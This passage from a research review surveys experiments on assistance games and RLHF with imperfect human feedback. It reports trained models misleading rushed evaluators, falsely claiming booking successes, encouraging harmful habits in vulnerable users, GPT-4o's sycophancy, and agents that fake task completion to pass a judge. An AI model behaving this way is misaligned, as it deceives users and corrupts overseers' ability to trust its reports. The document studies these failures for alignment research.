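- *Upper credible limit*: she favours arms that might plausibly turn out to be good, with some randomness. Researchers have used this rule as a model of how people play bandits.
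- *Gittins index*: she follows a strategy that is optimal for an endless game with discounting.

The assistant was a neural network that Chan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with one of these programs as its partner. They then paired it with each of the others. They also trained an assistant for a human who already knows the best arm and only slips at random, which is the usual assumption in preference learning. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total payoff over 50 rounds, compared with the human playing alone:

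| Human's actual rule | Assistant trained for that rule | Trained for ε-greedy | Trained for a human who knows the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With the correct model of the human, the assistant helped all four of the weaker learners. The human who used win-stay, lose-shift gained the most, as the theory in the previous section suggested. With help, her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. An assistant that assumed the human already knew the arms made things worse for four of the five learners.

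Assuming the wrong learning rule was also risky. The assistant raised the payoff in only 9 of the 20 possible mismatches between learning rules. The ε-greedy human gained only from an assistant trained for her own rule, yet that assistant helped all the weaker learners. An assistant trained for the Gittins index, the most sophisticated rule, lowered the payoff of four of the five learners. Choosing a human model because it describes a sensible person would therefore be a mistake.

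The loss with the correct model (−0.71) is a failure of training, because an assistant that simply copied the Gittins player would leave her payoff unchanged. The networks of 2019 were small, and today's methods would probably remove this loss. A stronger network would fit its assumed human more closely, but the assumption could still be wrong.

In a separate test, the assistant only had to infer how good the arms were from the human's first five choices. When it wrongly assumed that she already knew the arms, its belief gave the true payoff probabilities a lower density than the prior did for three of the five rules, so it would have done better in those cases to ignore her choices.

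Chan and colleagues also compared 12 variants of the learning rules and found that an assisted pair had less regret when the human's early choices revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Humans who followed less random rules were easier to help. In another version of the game, the assistant had to choose between pulling an arm itself and letting the human pull one. The trained assistant first tried arms for her, then watched what she chose, and then used what it had learned, much like the best plan in the tea-or-coffee example. Win-stay, lose-shift was less useful in this version because the assistant could not overrule the human's choices.

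These results all describe how programs learn. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that simple bandit rules are no substitute for real human strategies, and they call for research on how people learn in practice because the results are so sensitive to which rule is used.

### Hiding products from an imperfect chooser

Emmons and colleagues relaxed two assumptions by giving each player a partial view and making the human err. Their game has five products, each with two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. A product's value is the sum of the two. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant can hide any of the products. The human then picks one of the rest by the Boltzmann formula, using only the attribute she can see. Hiding a product with a low second attribute stops her from picking it, but it also means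 she can't use what she knows about its first attribute.

They ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting, with an assistant that always hid the same number of products and chose the least promising ones. When the assistant could see the second attribute of two products and the human chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four, which made the choice for her. As she became more accurate, hiding that many lost more reward than it gained. When the assistant had no private observations, each extra hidden product lowered the reward. The more it could see, the more it was worth hiding.

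The game is simple enough to calculate the average reward exactly for a human who chooses at random and one who always picks the best product she can see:

| Products hidden | Random chooser, assistant sees 2 | Perfect chooser, assistant sees 0 | Perfect chooser, assistant sees 2 | Perfect chooser, assistant sees all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
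| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

With a perfect chooser, the gain from hiding is small, at 0.02 when the assistant sees two products and about 0.08 when it sees all five. Telling her the second attribute of all five would be better still, with an average of 1.48, but the assistant in this game cannot send messages.

The assistant needs to know how accurate the human is, because the best number of products to hide depends on it. Suppose it sees two products and mistakes a perfect chooser for a random one. It then hides four, and she gets 1.21 on average, compared with 1.33 if it had hidden nothing. With the opposite mistake, a random chooser gets 1.05 instead of 1.21. Emmons and colleagues did not test an assistant that is wrong about the human's error rate. Their programmed human also infers nothing from a missing product,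 whereas a real customer might notice and look elsewhere. Emmons and colleagues suggest testing their results with people and in other games.

### Raters who see only the log

In Lang and colleagues' tests of RLHF, the assistant sees the whole world and the human sees only part of it. The tasks are the CUDA and NumPy installations described earlier. The human rater is a program with a fixed belief about what it means when a log shows no output, and it chooses between logs using the Boltzmann formula. Because the rater's values never change, the experiment isolates the effect of its partial view.

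Lang and colleagues first varied the rater's belief and the penalty for hidden errors or long logs, and checked when ordinary RLHF switches from one behaviour to another. Every result matched the theory in the CUDA task, and all but four did in the NumPy task. They then compared ordinary RLHF with a version that is given what the rater saw and believed. The table shows the behaviour each version learned, with its true value in brackets. The NumPy values leave out the value of installing Python.

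| Task and rater | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, rater suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | Install and discard errors (3) | Install and discard errors (3) |
| CUDA, 10% success, probability 0.9 | Install and log errors (−2.5) | Stop after the drivers (1) |
| NumPy, 50% success, rater assumes a quiet success with probability 0.9 | Stop after Python (0) | Install with the normal log (2) |
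| NumPy, 50% success, probability 0.1 | Install with the verbose log (1.5) | Install with the normal log (2) |

The version given the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three cases out of four, while ordinary RLHF found it in none, but the theory guarantees success only for the NumPy task. In the CUDA task, where some ambiguity remains, the algorithm learned a harmless reward function in one case and a harmful one in the other. Lang and colleagues attribute the harmless result to luck.

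The conditions were also unusually favourable. The algorithm received the rater's exact beliefs and exact choice probabilities, whereas a real system would have to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of comparisons. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement would remain if the designers had to guess the rater's beliefs.

In all three successful cases, the rater undervalued the behaviour that was best for it. For example, when the CUDA installation usually fails, the rater judges stopping to be worse than the failing policy that ordinary RLHF learned. A developer who asked the same rater to compare the two systems using the same logs would therefore choose the worse one.

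## Experiments with people and evidence from language models

A simulated human makes only the mistakes programmed into it, so the theory's predictions still need to be tested with real people. Only one of the studies below had people play an assistance game. The others trained language models on ratings or automated judgements, as RLHF does. They are relevant to assistance games because they show what happens when the source of feedback is easy to influence, sees too little or makes errors.

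### Building a house together

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, sets its game in a simplified version of Minecraft, the block-building video game. The human and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The reward parameter θ is a finished house, which only the human can see. An action earns 1 if it brings the grid one block closer to that house and loses 1 if it takes the grid one block further away. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant cannot keep a list of candidates the way it could with a handful of recipes.

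Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to find a best response to it, rather than looking for an optimal policy pair. Finding that best response is a POMDP. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to place a block were wrong and lost a point, so it learned to build almost nothing.

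Their own algorithm separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network uses the history of play to predict which block belongs in each cell, what the human will do next, how much reward is still to come and which assistant actions look promising. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate how the game could continue, and the network learns from the results. With a simulated human, the trained assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7 per cent.

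An assistant trained this way depends on its model of the human, so Laidlaw and colleagues tested several human models against recordings of five people building houses. Two models choose actions to maximise reward, and one of them, trained with PPO, approximates Boltzmann-rational choice. A third imitates the recordings, and a fourth combines imitation with planning. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to the actions people took when building alone.

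| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that maximise reward predicted people badly and built much too fast. Assistants trained with them also did worst when paired with the other models. This is evidence against using the Boltzmann formula as a ready-made description of people, although it comes from 18 recordings of one task. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell behind real builders. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the assistant for their human study with the model that both imitates and plans.

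Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants to balance the effects of practice. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when building alone.

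Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed similar ones. An assistant that treats behaviour as evidence about θ should do this, because the correction makes every plan with that mistake less likely.

The ratings make the comparison with the imitating assistant look more informative than it is. That assistant learned the expert's role from nine recordings, after preliminary training on 10,000 simulated games. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run full RLHF because a rater would struggle to judge single actions such as moving left or up. Their result supports training in an assistance game over imitation learned from little data, but does not show how either compares with RLHF.

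This study is the closest of the group to a CIRL game, and it keeps most of the original assumptions. The house never changes, and both players see the whole grid in the formal game. A transparent blueprint shows each participant exactly what to build, so participants don't have to decide what kind of house they want, as a real client would. However, participants could make mistakes, and the assistant had learned from people who made them.

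Laidlaw and colleagues outline a similar game for language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge the finished conversation against the task. The assistant would earn nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would work from the task itself. The proposal replaces a rater who can be fooled by appearances with an automated judge, so its success depends on how good that judge is.

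### Evaluators who run out of time

People who rate a language model's work often lack the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether models would learn to exploit this during training. One model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Another had to write short programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run and test it. They were all paid more for correct judgements.

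The training rewards came from automated substitutes for these people. For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. The table shows how people's judgements changed after RLHF.

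| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. For programs, this closely matches deceptive inflation. The rate of wrong judgements counts both bad programs that people accepted and good programs that they rejected. Approval minus correctness equals the rate of the first error minus the rate of the second. If correctness stayed the same, both figures rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the new errors were bad programs that people accepted.

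Evaluators found the trained model's invented quotations and statistics more convincing than the original model's. The trained model also wrote some faulty, hard-to-read programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem.

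The setting is far from a full assistance game because the human can only accept or reject finished work. Her goal also never changes, since a correct answer stays correct. Her view is incomplete mainly because she has too little time to read the passage or follow the code, but she learns as little from material she hasn't read as she would if it were hidden.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how typical the training was. They found that the code cut each passage to about a tenth of the average length before giving it to the model. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86 to 88 per cent as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The model therefore usually could not find the right answer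 and the reward models could not recognise it, so the main way to score well was to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original set-up it had stayed at about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between two answers. When they kept the newer model but again shortened its passage and hid the passage from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They count only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking. Wen and colleagues had reported a weaker effect, in which approval rose without a gain in correctness, so this last run does not settle whether people would still have been misled.

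The critics tested one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result, where the code truncated about a third of the problems. In a reply on the same page, Wen's team says that shortened inputs are common in RLHF and that it withheld the passage to imitate people with no time to read it.

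This dispute does not undermine the measurements of people. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. The experiment also put the model in a harder position than the case Lang and colleagues analysed. In their theory the assistant sees the whole world and could choose to do good work, whereas the model in the experiment often lacked the facts it needed. The retest also fits their theory, because once both the reward model and the model being trained had the passage, learning to answer correctly earned more reward.

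*Machine Bullshit* (2025) partly supports Wen and colleagues. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating, but four kinds of misleading language became more common on a marketplace test: empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with literally true statements. These results concern the model's language, which can be misleading without producing a false belief.

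### Training on users' approval

Paid evaluators usually judge a model without revealing much about themselves. Ordinary users reveal a lot, which gives a model more to exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation:

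- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful habits, and the trained model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the model learned to claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to make them more likely to do it.
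- In political conversations, the model learned to agree with users' views, including extreme ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings, but only the advice conversations closely resemble the influence incentives that Carroll and colleagues described. In the advice simulation, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the model more highly, so changing what they did made them easier to please. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The booking failure comes from the user's partial view, as in the CUDA example, and the failures in the other two settings come from users who reward agreement.

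In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also made most users resistant to flattery. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average results for all users would not reveal this. The model scored about the same as before training on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

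Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped claiming false successes and more often discouraged users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

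The experiment does not test the prediction that longer horizons make influence more attractive, because most conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiment also had no real users, since repeatedly deploying such models would be expensive and could raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators as support, but the doubts about that experiment also weaken this support.

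On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

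OpenAI therefore blamed the failure partly on the ratings. The company also describes testing new models on a small number of users and looking at the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, such a test can favour the model that flatters them, just as the programmed rater in the previous section would have chosen the worse system from its logs.

OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if users come to regret flattery. But by Carroll and colleagues' theorem, a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a model to change what satisfies users.

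The GPT-4o case shows that training on user approval is a concern with real users as well as simulated ones. Chandna and colleagues criticise Wen's experiment but accept that optimising for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. (Carroll is an author of both that critique and the study of simulated users.) Neither source shows a deployed model picking out a small vulnerable group, so the evidence for that part of Williams and colleagues' result still comes from simulation.

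### Correcting an unreliable judge

If a judge makes errors at a known rate, the training algorithm can allow for them. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A separate model receives the final screenshot and the user's instruction, then outputs 1 if it classifies the task as completed and 0 if not.

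Let r be the truth and r̃ the judge's answer. The judge wrongly passes a failed task with probability e₋ and wrongly fails a completed one with probability e₊. A failed task therefore gets an average score of e₋, and a completed one gets 1 − e₊. In general,

E[r̃ | r] = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) · r.

Solving for r gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

Suppose the judge passes 20 per cent of failures and fails 10 per cent of successes. The method then gives a pass a reward of 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 and a fail a reward of −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. On average, a completed task receives 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a failed task receives 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, so the judge's errors cancel. The two error rates, e₊ and e₋, must add up to less than 1, because otherwise a pass would be no more likely after a success than after a failure.

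Nobody knows the true error rates, so Sumyk and Kosovan estimated them separately for each operating system, using correctly labeled tasks that they kept out of training. They then trained either one agent for each system or one agent for all three. The table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks the agents completed.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
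| Separate agents, raw judgements | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected judgements | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |
| One agent, raw judgements | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent, corrected judgements | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |

The raw judgements were already useful, and the correction added an average of 5.1 points for separate agents and 1.6 for the single agent. The larger gain is surprising because, with fixed error rates, the correction subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another, so it cannot change which policy has the highest expected score. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this and note that the scale of rewards can still affect training in practice. The correction has a clearer purpose for the single agent, which learns from all three systems, because it puts judgements with different error rates on the same scale, yet the gain there was smaller. The results have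 no margins of error, so some of the difference could be chance.

A larger difficulty is that error rates may depend on what the agent does. Suppose the agent from the example learns to make the screen look as if the task is done without doing it, and the judge passes this 95 per cent of the time. The corrected reward averages (0.95 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 1.07, more than the 1 it would earn for completing the task. The agent then learns to fake success, as it would with raw judgements. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for different kinds of task. Separate estimates would not help if real and faked successes occur in the same kind of task.

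*ContextRL* (2026) illustrates how a judge's errors can depend on the information it is given. In one pass through its training data, a model that handles both images and text produced about 230,000 responses. About 20,600 of them, or 8.9 per cent, had the right final answer but reasoning that a better-informed automated judge rejected. A judge that checked only the answers would have rewarded all of these. The better-informed judge may have made mistakes too, but the result suggests that giving judges more information would reduce some of the apparent noise.

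Of these studies, the computer-use experiment is the least like an assistance game. No human takes part in the training, and the instruction gives the agent its goal, so the agent has no θ to infer from a person's behaviour. The experiment examines how an agent can learn from a faulty report of success, a kind of signal that a CIRL assistant never receives.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies used real participants and separately varied the reward, what people could see and the noise in their feedback. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change, but their results are theorems. In Wen and colleagues' study, people had too little time to see all the evidence or think it through, so mistakes caused by missing evidence are hard to distinguish from errors of judgement. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once.

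The building game would be a practical setting for such a test. Experimenters could replace the blueprint halfway through, hide part of the grid from one player, or randomly alter some of the participant's actions in the assistant's record. Using every combination of these changes would give eight conditions, including one with no changes. In each condition, experimenters could compare an assistant that expects the changes with one that does not.

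The combinations matter because different problems can produce the same evidence. If the assistant's record shows a window where the old blueprint had a wall, the participant may have changed her goal, failed to see the wall or placed the wrong block, or the record may be wrong. An assistant that takes a mistake for a new goal will add more windows, and one that makes the opposite error will brick up the window she wanted.
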